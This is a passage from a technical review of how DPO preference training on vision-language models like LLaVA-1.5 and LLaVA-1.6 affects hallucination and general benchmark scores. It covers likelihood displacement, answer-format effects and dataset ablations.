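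A misprint can also change whether a result looks like a gain or a loss. Sarkar and colleagues give the base model's MME-Hall score as 648.3 in their main results but as 684.3 in a supplementary table, apparently with two digits swapped. HALVA-7B scored 665.0, which is 16.7 points above the first figure and 19.3 below the second.

### Lost ability or a changed answer format

Exact matching can penalise a correct answer for its length. If a GQA question asks what colour a bicycle is and the reference is "red", a model that replies "The bicycle is red" scores zero. On TextVQA, too, a full sentence will usually match none of the human answers. Preference pairs often consist of long descriptions, so training on them could plausibly make a model wordier on short questions too, which would lower its score even if its visual ability had not changed. The 16.7-point GQA loss in the DA-DPO study is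 almost 40 standard errors, which rules out sampling error but not a change in answer format.

Changing the format of a question can shift scores by this much. Rosenthal and colleagues tested seven models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions in 48 equivalent formats. They varied only the option labels, the punctuation around them and the separators between options, and they rotated the options to cancel any preference for a position. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.3 per cent in the standard format, which labels the options (a), (b) and so on. It averaged 48.5 per cent over all 48 formats and scored 77.5 per cent in a format chosen for its results on another benchmark.

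Much of the difference comes from how the model's software splits text into tokens. It can fuse an opening bracket with the letter after it, so the bare letter the model should repeat never appears in its input. Rosenthal and colleagues also counted "A." as wrong when the correct answer was "A". In the worst case, only 56 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers on V\*Bench were valid option labels. Across all models, though, they found that such failures explained little of the variation.

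MMBench scores vary less with prompt format, but one of the alternative formats still lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 3.3 points, twice the largest loss in the MMBench comparison of released models. Within MMStar, *Promptception* (2025) found that questions from ScienceQA were the most sensitive to prompt wording and those from SEED-Bench the least. These studies changed only the prompt, so they do not show that preference training makes a model more sensitive to format.

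A stable multiple-choice score also does not prove that free answers are unharmed. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the options and had a language model judge the replies, the ranking of the seven models on A-OKVQA was almost unrelated to their multiple-choice ranking (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 means the same order). On V\*Bench the correlation was 0.67.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by marking the raw answers of the base and trained models twice, first with the official exact match and then with a judge given the question and the reference answer. The judge would accept any answer with the same meaning as the reference, so "The bicycle is red" and "red" would both count. Both models need the second marking because the base model also loses points for harmless differences in wording. If a 16-point gap between the models shrank to 2, about 14 points of it would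 be due to answer format. Comparing the average number of words per answer would be a quick check.

Researchers could also score GQA without written answers, as SEED-Bench does, by comparing the likelihood a model assigns to the reference answer with the likelihoods of a few plausible wrong ones. A model that still ranks the correct answer "red" above "blue" and "green" has kept the ability the question was meant to test. Its wordiness would still be a fault, since the prompt asks for a single word or phrase, but a clearer prompt or a little short-answer training might fix it.

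## Why the training could lower unrelated scores, in theory

Training on image descriptions could lower a GQA score by changing the format of the model's answers. DPO could also make good answers less likely, change the model's behaviour on tasks the training pairs don't cover, or teach it to prefer answers for reasons unrelated to the image. Each of these effects would lower scores in a different pattern, so experiments can in principle tell them apart. Most of the theory comes from work on text-only models, and it is uncertain how far it applies to vision-language models.

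### The chosen answer can become less likely

The mDPO team added its anchor term because DPO can lower its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose the base model gives the chosen description a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −105, and training moves them to −110 and −135. The log-ratios are then −10 and −30. With β at 0.1, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-10-(-30)]\big)=-\log\sigma(2)=0.127.$$

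The model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen description, even though the drop in loss from 0.693 suggests that the training worked.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls during training but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The lost probability has to go to other answers. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Both kinds occurred in text models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained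 most.

Their explanation uses the vector $W_z$ that a model stores for each word $z$. Apart from a term that is the same for every word, the log-probability of any third word rises at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle .$$

Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how negative a word is, with 1 for "No", 1.2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, the difference is −0.2, so on this coordinate the training favours positive words such as "Yes". When two answers are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining difference can push the model in an unhelpful direction.

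For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors along the chosen and rejected answers. When they trained models on 512-pair sets with different scores, the chosen answers lost more probability in the higher-scoring sets. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict how much probability was lost, so pairs that share most of their wording, like those of RLHF-V, are not necessarily the most harmful. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, so matching the lengths, as the RLAIF-V team did, may also limit displacement.

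### Where the lost probability goes

Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes a "squeezing effect", in which probability concentrates on the outputs that were already most likely. This happens because of the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores for the next word into probabilities. A training step that lowers one word's probability raises the raw scores of all other words in proportion to their current probabilities.

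Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and one large training step (of size 1) pushes down the third. The new probabilities are about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.002. The second word loses far more probability than the third, although nothing in the data counted against it. If the second word was correct and the first merely common, the correct word has become less likely. But the first word is still the most likely, and the LLaVA-1.5 evaluation always picks the most likely word, so squeezing on a question would not by itself change the model's answer to it. To lower a benchmark score, training must also change which word is most likely on other images and questions.

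*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to vision-language models. It argues that the most damaging rejected answers are ones the model would hardly ever write, and recommends sampling rejected answers from the model itself. However, standard DPO did not lower either general score the paper reports for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. MMBench stayed at 84.9 and MMMU rose from 70.2 to 71.1.

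Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, attribute hallucinations to displacement and argue that the lost probability goes to outputs typical of the language model. In their DPO run on InternVL3, the chosen answers' reward (β times the log-ratio) rose, then declined to about +2. A reward of zero means no change from the reference model, so these answers were still more likely than before training, and the decline does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement. Huang and colleagues' remedy weakens the penalty on the rejected answer once the gap between the two answers' rewards is large enough. With it, the 14B model scored 89.22 on POPE, compared with 86.89 under standard DPO, but its MMBench score was 0.830 in both cases. These results suggest that displacement matters for hallucination, but give no sign that it lowers general scores.

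Some displacement may even be useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that the best answer may be missing from the data, in which case both listed answers should lose probability to it. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) reports that results tend to be better when both likelihoods fall slightly. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some decline. If answers $y$ come from the reference model, then

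$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\le 0,$$

so their average log-probability must fall as soon as the model changes at all. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Rafailov and colleagues concluded from this that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. But the identity covers all of the reference model's answers, and the chosen ones could still gain while the rejected ones lose more.

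Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive to counter displacement. It adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In a toy comparison in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), standard DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero. DPO-Positive kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but did not raise it, whereas adding an ordinary supervised term did. If displacement causes the drop in general benchmark scores, terms like these, or mDPO's anchor, should make the drop smaller.

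### Nothing in the loss covers other tasks

DPO derives from a reinforcement-learning objective that measures KL divergence on answers the model writes during training, but DPO itself computes log-ratios only for the two answers in each pair. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data compare only the first two. One trained model might give them 0.79, 0.11 and 0.10, and another 0.079, 0.011 and 0.91. The ratio between the first two answers is the same in both models, so the DPO loss is identical, but the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.29 for the first model and 1.83 for the second. Song and colleagues prove that this divergence can be infinite when the data leave some answers out.

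A benchmark question is even further from the training pairs because its image and wording are also new. A dataset of photo descriptions has no pair about a chart, a street sign or a multiple-choice letter, so the loss would not measure changes in the model's answers to such questions. Those answers are likely to change, because all these tasks use the same weights. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also shifted the probabilities of similar answers in other pairs. Such shifts need not be harmful, but the training does nothing to correct those that are.

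*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a way to predict how much training will lower unrelated scores. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured how far its scores fell on unrelated tests. KL divergence from the base model on the new task explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers caused less divergence and less forgetting than supervised training on answers from elsewhere. If DPO behaves similarly, on-policy pairs should cause less forgetting. But the study compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, and DPO usually takes its answers from a fixed set, even when the model wrote them.

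### What β can and cannot hold in place

The gap between the log-ratios must reach 20 to bring the loss down to 0.127 at β = 0.1, but only 4 at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point, but only if training continues until the loss levels off. The effect could be different in a short run, because β also multiplies the gradient. At the first step, a pair's gradient is five times as large at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1. The two gradients are equal when the gap reaches about 5, and beyond that the larger β gives the smaller gradient.

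The reference model also constrains training less than the formula suggests. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that when each prompt has one pair and one label, as in most datasets of this kind, the minimum of the loss does not depend on the reference model for any β. The loss can always fall further if the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers widens. In practice the model stays near its starting point because training uses small steps and stops early, so the learning rate and the number of updates may matter as much as β.

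Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, tested a wide range of β on a text-only 7B model and averaged its scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge. DPO at β = 0.1 raised the average from 39.86 to 41.02. The model did best with β near 0.02 and lost almost all ability at 0.002, which fits the idea that too weak a constraint (a low β) destroys general ability. But DPO also penalises every word of a rejected answer, including the correct ones. When the researchers reduced the penalty on words whose suppression would work against the chosen answers, the model scored 47.82 at β = 0.002, its best result. General ability may therefore depend more on what the training suppresses than on how much it lets the model change.

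Suppose the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Hu and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any minimum of a DPO-type loss that improves the model on the poor prompts must make it worse on the ideal ones. A stronger base model has more prompts on which it can get worse in this way. But "ideal" here means that the model's probabilities match human preferences in exact proportion. A model whose confidence in the right option rises from an ideal 80 per cent to 90 per cent has become worse by this definition, even though its MMBench score doesn't fall.

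### Learning the style of the chosen answers

Zhao and colleagues matched the style of their pairs so that DPO would not teach the model GPT-4's phrasing instead of the facts. DPO could do so because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its words, so small stylistic changes add up. In a pair of 100-word answers, raising the log-probability of each chosen word by 0.1 and lowering that of each rejected word by 0.1 produces the full gap of 20. The model can reach that gap without learning anything specific about the hallucinated object in the rejected answer.

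The training would probably make answers on general benchmarks wordier, which would lower GQA and TextVQA scores and could raise LLaVA-Bench scores. The BPO-trained model's GQA and LLaVA-Bench scores fit this pattern. Its lower SEED-Bench score fits less well, because answers on that benchmark are option letters, which leave little room for differences in style.

Qiu and colleagues blame a related imbalance between easy and hard pairs. They held back a tenth of the BPO data and sorted it by how clearly other models could separate the two answers in each pair. During training, rewards stayed higher on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. They call this overfitting, but easy pairs would also earn higher rewards in training without overfitting. The result shows that the model learns easy pairs more readily, but not that this lowers its general scores.

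### Choosing an answer without the image

An experiment in the mDPO paper removed the images and showed that a model can learn preferences from text alone. This can happen if rejected answers mention unusual objects or use more confident wording. At β = 0.1, once the model has used such clues to create a gap of 20 between the log-probability ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, which leaves little training signal for learning from the picture. The model may then rely more on what is typical, and say that a green banana in a photograph is yellow.

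Huang and colleagues found that, as answers grew longer, their method kept on average 4.66 per cent more attention on the image than DPO did. Both models were trained, so the comparison does not show that DPO reduced attention below the base model's level. A more direct test would run a general benchmark with and without its images, before and after training. If only the score with images fell, the model would be benefiting less from them.

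### The case for higher scores

Better grounding should also help on general tests. A model that has learned to name objects from the image should give fewer wrong answers about existence, colour and number, which MME, GQA and SEED-Bench all partly test. The benefit should be greatest for a weak base model, which makes more such mistakes. The large rise in MiniGPT-4's MME score fits this, although much of it came from the model losing a bias towards answering "yes". Better grounding has no obvious benefit for translation, arithmetic or reading small print.

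### Predictions

The entries below are inferences from these arguments, and some are much less certain than others.

| Explanation | More pairs | Larger β | Source of the answers | Stronger base model | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Larger loss, especially if pairs conflict | Smaller loss | Worst if the model represents both answers alike, or would rarely write the rejected one | Smaller loss, since its likeliest answer is more often right | Chosen answers lose probability |
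| Drift on untrained tasks | Larger loss, unless the pairs cover those tasks | Smaller loss | Smaller loss with on-policy answers | Larger loss, since it has more to lose | Charts, reading, multiple choice |
| Learning style | Larger loss if all pairs share the same difference | Smaller loss | Worst if different writers produced the two answers | Smaller loss if its style already resembles the chosen answers | GQA and TextVQA fall, LLaVA-Bench may rise |
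| Neglect of the image | No help from more pairs of the same kind | Smaller loss | Worst if the text reveals which answer is false | No clear prediction | Scores fall with images but not without them |
| Better grounding | Larger gain | Smaller gain | Best if rejected answers contain the model's own mistakes | Smaller gain | Existence, colour and counting |

All four explanations for a drop in scores predict a smaller drop at a larger β, so varying β alone cannot separate them. Varying the source of the answers is more informative, because on-policy pairs should reduce drift and differences in style but could worsen displacement if the model represents its own two answers alike. Experiments on dataset size also need to hold the number of weight updates constant. More pairs usually mean more updates, so without this control researchers cannot separate the effect of additional data from that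 of longer training.

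## Experiments that change only the preference dataset

In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple trained one base model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, many times, changing one component at a time to separate causes that are mixed together in released models. Depending on the preference dataset, the LLaVA-Bench score rose or fell by up to 10 points, and the MM-Vet score fell by as much as 7. TextVQA and GQA scores never fell by more than 2 points, whereas Qiu and colleagues list a 16.7-point GQA loss for the BPO-trained model.

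LLaVA-1.6-7B starts well above LLaVA-1.5-7B on the free-text tests, scoring 43.9 on MM-Vet and 80.9 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with the older model's published 31.1 and 65.4. The Apple team scored all its models with the same in-house program. It ran four general benchmarks but not MMBench or MME, so the study has no multiple-choice test and no separate scores for skills such as counting. It measured hallucination with POPE and MMHal-Bench. The researchers disagreed with MMHal-Bench's text-only judge in 21 of 96 cases, so they added a version in which GPT-4o also receives the image. They measured coverage on detailed descriptions.

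### Three public datasets, in full and at equal size

The team applied plain DPO to three public datasets: a later, larger release of RLHF-V with 5,700 human-corrected pairs, POVID with 17,000 pairs, and VLFeedback with 80,000. It then trained again on 5,000 random examples from each to separate the effect of a dataset's size from that of its content.

| Training data | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | TextVQA | GQA | POPE | MMHal-Bench (GPT-4o) | Coverage |
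|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 80.85 | 43.94 | 64.85 | 64.23 | 86.40 | 2.75 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V, 5.7k | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.75 | 62.89 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 64.26 |
| POVID, 17k | 78.05 | 40.60 | 64.56 | 64.12 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 73.48 |
| VLFeedback, 80k | 90.55 | 43.85 | 62.93 | 62.54 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 66.67 |
| RLHF-V, 5k | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.85 | 63.35 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 64.68 |
| POVID, 5k | 81.89 | 43.39 | 64.90 | 64.34 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 71.80 |
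| VLFeedback, 5k | 83.10 | 43.21 | 65.06 | 64.09 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 68.03 |

Under the two-standard-error rule, a change from this base model stands out from sampling error if it reaches about 10 points on LLaVA-Bench, 6.7 on MM-Vet, 1.3 on TextVQA or 0.8 on GQA. Training on the full RLHF-V dataset lowered scores by 10.3 points on LLaVA-Bench, 6.8 on MM-Vet and 1.3 on GQA, all above their thresholds. It also gave the best MMHal-Bench score of the three full datasets. Coverage fell by almost four points, so the model was describing less of each image. Shorter answers could explain part of the loss on LLaVA-Bench, but not the loss on GQA, where answers are already short.

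These results provide little evidence about RLHF-V as a method, because the Apple team replaced RLHF-V's weighted loss with plain DPO and trained a different, stronger model on answers from Muffin and other models.

VLFeedback had almost the opposite effect. It raised the 7B model's LLaVA-Bench score to about 90.6, above the 88.35 of the untrained LLaVA-1.6-34B, which is nearly five times as large. But the model answered about 96 fewer questions correctly on TextVQA and 213 fewer on GQA, and its POPE score fell by 4.6 points. The 34B model scores 69.5 on TextVQA and 67.1 on GQA, so the trained 7B model had clearly not caught up with it in vision. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose because its answers better matched the judge's preferences.

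With only 5,000 examples, training on VLFeedback no longer lowered scores on TextVQA, GQA and POPE, but most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench disappeared too. RLHF-V still lowered LLaVA-Bench by 8.8 points and GQA by 0.9, while samples of the same size from VLFeedback and POVID did no measurable harm, so a dataset's content matters as well as its size. Amirloo and colleagues write that MM-Vet scores moved further from the base model's as datasets grew, which is true of POVID and RLHF-V. With VLFeedback, however, the MM-Vet score was slightly closer to the base model's at 80,000 pairs than at 5,000.

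More data also meant more weight updates. The team tried 3, 5 and 7 passes through the data and batches of 16, 32 and 48 pairs. With these settings, a run on 5,000 pairs would have made at most about 2,200 updates, and a run on 80,000 pairs would have made at least 5,000. VLFeedback's score losses could therefore come from the extra updates rather than the extra pairs.

The team also searched over learning rates and four values of β (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) and reported the best result for each method. The paper does not say how the team weighed the benchmarks to pick the best result, or which settings it chose. Two rows of the table may therefore differ in β and learning rate as well as in data. The search probably also made the drops in benchmark scores look smaller, since another team using the same data without tuning could have trained a worse model.

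Each row also reports only one result, with no estimate of how much it would vary if the team repeated the training. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) shows why this matters, using a text-only model, Llama-3-8B. In one comparison, a model trained on a random third of a dataset won 33.1 per cent of its matches against GPT-3.5-Turbo on one test, and a model trained on a carefully selected third won 50.9 per cent. Averaged over three random seeds, the win rates were 47.1 and 47.8 per cent. The Apple results give similar reason for caution, since the two RLHF-V runs share most of their pairs but their MM-Vet scores differ by 2.6 points.

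### Changing the questions, the chosen answers or the rejected answers

Amirloo and colleagues changed parts of the VLFeedback dataset to find out which ones matter. Its questions come from nine datasets. GPT-4V wrote about 37 per cent of its answers and the LLaVA-1.5 models about 35 per cent. The team first replaced the rejected answers by giving GPT-4 each question with its chosen answer and having it rewrite that answer with plausible errors. A reader who sees only the rewritten answer should not be able to tell that it is wrong. One example in GPT-4's instructions changes the title of a quilting book to "Sewing Masters".

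The team next limited the questions to LLaVA-Instruct, which the base model had already seen in instruction tuning, and kept these corrupted answers as the rejected ones. Two further versions used the same questions, but one took all its chosen answers from GPT-4V and the other took them all from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Every run used 5,000 pairs.

| Questions | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | TextVQA | GQA |
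|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 80.85 | 43.94 | 64.85 | 64.23 |
| Nine datasets | Various models | Various models | 83.10 | 43.21 | 65.06 | 64.09 |
| Nine datasets | Various models | GPT-4 corruptions | 86.65 | 37.98 | 65.20 | 63.87 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Various models | GPT-4 corruptions | 86.55 | 41.47 | 65.13 | 64.25 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | GPT-4V | GPT-4 corruptions | 86.77 | 40.14 | 65.06 | 64.02 |
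| LLaVA-Instruct | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4 corruptions | 88.64 | 42.16 | 65.30 | 64.19 |

Corrupting the rejected answers changed MM-Vet the most, lowering the score from 43.21 to 37.98, the equivalent of about 11 fully correct answers out of 218. That was 6.0 points below the base model. The other three corrupted versions lost less: 2.5 points with familiar questions, 1.8 with LLaVA-1.5's answers as the chosen ones, and 3.8 with GPT-4V's. All these losses are below the 6.7-point threshold, so the order of the four versions is uncertain. TextVQA and GQA hardly changed in any of them, which suggests that the model's ability to interpret images and read text was unaffected.

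The team had suggested that MM-Vet requires specialised knowledge, which VLFeedback's diverse questions might partly supply. Their ablation does not support this. The version that combined the most diverse questions with corrupted answers scored lowest on MM-Vet, and switching to questions the model had already seen raised the score.

It is also surprising that chosen answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model in training, worked at least as well as GPT-4V's on every general benchmark. However, the team used only the LLaVA answers that GPT-4V had ranked best for their question. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that results in text-only models depended mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on that of the rejected ones. The Apple results don't fit that pattern well, but they come from a single small study of a different kind of model.

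The paper's summary table includes only the version with LLaVA-1.5's answers, under the name VLFeedbackCorrupted. It therefore shows an MM-Vet loss of 1.8 points for this way of making pairs but omits the loss of 6.0.

The corruptions also had to be convincing. In side experiments, performance dropped when the team used a weaker language model to insert the errors, and also when they added an obvious marker such as "This response is factually incorrect." One would expect this if DPO can learn preferences from the text alone.

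### Rejected answers from a model that cannot see properly

Amirloo and colleagues also proposed a way to make rejected answers, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), which needs no GPT model or human annotator. The base model writes the rejected answer with most of the image hidden, so it has to fill in the rest with what is typical.

The image reaches the language model as a long series of vectors. For each vector $i$, BDHS draws a random number $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1 and lets the model attend to that vector only if $\rho_i\ge\rho_{\mathrm{th}}$. The team set $\rho_{\mathrm{th}}$ to 0.99, which leaves about one vector in a hundred visible. The chosen answer comes from existing instruction data, and BDHS cuts each of its sentences at a random point. The model keeps the beginning, $y_{k,1}$, and writes a new ending for sentence $k$:

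$$\tilde y_{k,2}\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\,|\,\tilde x,\;y_{<k},\;y_{k,1}\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the question with the masked image, and $y_{<k}$ is the correct text of all earlier sentences. Errors therefore do not build up from one sentence to the next, and the rejected answer keeps the structure of the chosen one. If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word half the time. A separate model then compares the meaning of the two complete answers. If they are too similar, BDHS generates a new rejected answer, making at most five attempts in total. The last attempt does not use the correct text as a guide.

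Given a masked photograph of a blue and red jetliner, the model described the plane as white. It misread a masked street sign for "Telegraph Hill" and "Greenwich Road" as Broadway and Spring Street. When the team added heavy noise to the image instead of masking it, the model often described the picture as blurry, which is a poor example of a hallucination.

When applied to POVID's questions and chosen answers (5,000 pairs), BDHS left general ability almost unchanged. LLaVA-Bench rose to 86.33, while MM-Vet was 43.4, TextVQA 65.07 and GQA 63.97. Coverage rose by 7.5 points and POPE by 2.4. But BDHS did not reduce hallucination on MMHal-Bench, where it scored 2.71 with GPT-4o as judge, slightly below the base model's 2.75. Using GPT-4V's corruptions of the same chosen answers as the rejected answers raised the score to 2.93. A version of BDHS that generated the rejected answers afresh during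 training scored 2.99 on MMHal-Bench and 43.12 on MM-Vet, although GQA slipped to 63.65.

Overlap in wording is not enough to explain why GPT-4's corruptions lowered MM-Vet. A corrupted copy shares most of its text with the chosen answer, which could cause likelihood displacement, but BDHS pairs also share a lot of text and lowered MM-Vet by only about half a point. Likelihood displacement may still be the cause if the two kinds of pair differ in how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are.

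Combining the online version with POVID's original pairs gave an MM-Vet score of 45.46, the highest of any 7B model in the study. The gain was only 1.5 points, and the team tried many BDHS variants. When noisy images replaced masks, MM-Vet scores ranged from 38.8 to 41.4 across five noise levels, with no clear trend.

### Fresh answers during training

In online DPO, the model writes two new answers to a question during training, and a judge, here LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one. The dataset supplies only the images and questions. Mixed DPO takes half its training pairs from the stored dataset and half from the model.

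| Images and questions | Training | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | TextVQA | GQA | MMHal-Bench (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID, 17k | DPO | 78.63 | 40.60 | 64.56 | 64.12 | 3.07 |
| | Online DPO | 82.61 | 43.26 | 64.88 | 64.31 | 2.94 |
| | Mixed DPO | 82.75 | 42.80 | 64.93 | 64.47 | 3.10 |
| RLHF-V, 5.7k | DPO | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.75 | 62.89 | 3.26 |
| | Online DPO | 79.66 | 41.01 | 64.94 | 64.05 | 3.27 |
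| | Mixed DPO | 78.46 | 41.10 | 65.06 | 64.10 | 3.16 |

On the RLHF-V dataset, online DPO kept the images and questions but replaced the answers, and LLaVA-1.6 reached the same MMHal-Bench score as it did with the original answers. It also recovered 9.1 of the 10.3 points it had lost on LLaVA-Bench with those answers, 3.9 of the 6.8 lost on MM-Vet and 1.2 of the 1.3 lost on GQA. Most of the loss therefore came from the original answers, and the model could have hallucinated less without losing as much general ability.

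The quality of the judge may also affect general scores. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers to POVID's questions, its MM-Vet score fell to 40.73, about as low as with POVID's stored pairs. The other general scores were within about two points of those with the 34B judge. The 7B model agreed with the labels in the three datasets 79 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 99 per cent for the 34B model.

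Small differences on LLaVA-Bench deserve little weight here. The paper gives the base model's score as 80.85 in most places but 78.96 beside the online DPO results, and it lists both 78.05 and 78.63 for what appears to be the same POVID-trained model.

### Other losses and reinforcement learning

Amirloo and colleagues also kept the full POVID dataset and changed the loss. Let $u$ be β times the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The three losses they compared can then be written as

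$$\text{DPO: }\log(1+e^{-u}),\qquad \text{SLiC: }\max(0,\,1-u),\qquad \text{IPO: }(1-u)^2.$$

Unlike DPO, SLiC stops widening the gap once $u$ reaches 1, and IPO pulls the gap back if it goes beyond that point. With the β values the team tried for IPO (0.8 to 1.0), the target gap is only about 0.5 to 1.25, depending on which version of the formula the team used. DPO at β = 0.1 has barely begun to level off at a gap that small.

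IPO scored 43.99 on MM-Vet, 64.47 on GQA and 82.34 on LLaVA-Bench, all slightly above the base model. It also did a little better than DPO on MMHal-Bench (3.11 against 3.07). SLiC scored 41.51, 64.11 and 81.99 on the three general tests. DPO, using the same 17,000 pairs, scored 3.3 points below the base model on MM-Vet. The difference between DPO and IPO is consistent with the idea that scores fall less when training changes the model less, but sampling error could also produce a difference of that size.

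For reinforcement learning, the team trained reward models on the preference pairs and tried two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. PPO limits how far each update can change the model. RLOO samples four answers per question and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three.

The reward models trained on POVID and RLHF-V each did badly on the other dataset. One trained on POVID identified the preferred answer in 99 per cent of unseen POVID pairs but in only 34 per cent of RLHF-V pairs, well below chance. A reward model trained on RLHF-V, starting from LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right on 12 per cent of POVID pairs. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to recognise edited text. The edited answer is the wrong one in POVID but the right one in RLHF-V, so a model that relies on signs of editing in one dataset picks the wrong answer in the other. A model trained with DPO on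 either dataset could learn the same shortcut.

Reinforcement learning with the POVID reward model was unstable, and the answers collapsed. With a reward model trained on VLFeedback and POVID's images and questions, PPO and RLOO both worked but did not clearly beat DPO. PPO scored 80.17 and RLOO 78.72 on LLaVA-Bench, 40.51 and 42.25 on MM-Vet, 63.90 and 63.59 on TextVQA, and 64.04 and 63.72 on GQA. The team reports in a footnote that models trained with a higher β did better on the benchmarks than models that had higher reward but moved further from the reference model. The team gives no scores for each β, so readers can't tell which benchmarks improved or by how much.

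### The same datasets on other base models

An earlier experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B gave very different results. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID and compared it with other datasets without matching their sizes. The table shows the change from the base model in each study, using the full datasets and plain DPO.

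| Dataset | LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.6 | MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 | MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | +2.0 | −10.3 | +0.4 | −6.8 |
| POVID | +4.1 | −2.8 | +0.4 | −3.3 |
| VLFeedback | −1.3 | +9.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

On LLaVA-Bench, each of the three datasets raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The changes for LLaVA-1.5 are small enough to be noise, and POVID's gain on MM-Vet depends on the baseline. In their ablation, Zhou and colleagues give the untrained model the same general benchmark scores that they give the VLFeedback-trained model elsewhere in the paper, which is probably a copying error. Against that baseline, POVID would lower the MM-Vet score by 0.3.

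Zhou and colleagues also ran MMBench, which the Apple study lacks. LLaVA-1.5 started at 63.0 and gained 0.6 points with RLHF-V, 0.9 with VLFeedback and 1.7 with POVID under plain DPO. Its score fell only with the human rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF, by 2.6 points. In an independent test, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, ran POVID's released weights, which had also gone through a second training stage with noisy images, on ten benchmarks. All ten scores were at least slightly above LLaVA-1.5's.

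One explanation for the contrast is that LLaVA-1.6 already wrote better answers than those in RLHF-V and POVID, whereas LLaVA-1.5 could still improve by training on them. That fits the prediction that a stronger model has more to lose. But in *When Prompts Override Vision* (April 2026), the weaker model lost more. After DPO on pairs written mostly by the models being trained, the stronger Qwen2-VL-7B held steady on general benchmarks, while LLaVA-1.5-7B slipped slightly on some. Model size may matter as well. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), reinforcement learning slightly lowered general scores at 7B but raised MMBench by 3 per cent at 13B. Neither paper tests the Apple datasets on another model, so the evidence for RLHF-V's large losses is still limited to LLaVA-1.6-7B.

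## Experiments on who wrote the chosen and rejected answers

When the Apple team had LLaVA-1.6 write its own answers to RLHF-V's questions, most of the loss in general ability disappeared. In most later experiments on LLaVA-1.5, the model hallucinated less after training on answers it wrote itself. The evidence that such answers protect general scores is much weaker. In the one study here that compares several kinds of training on shared data and reports general results, ordinary DPO lowered the total score on four tests by 3.86 points. Iterative DPO, which adds pairs sampled from the model, lowered it by 2.98, a difference of only about 0.2 points per test.

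### Three ways of making a pair

Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, sort earlier methods by how they produce the two answers, and find a weakness in each.

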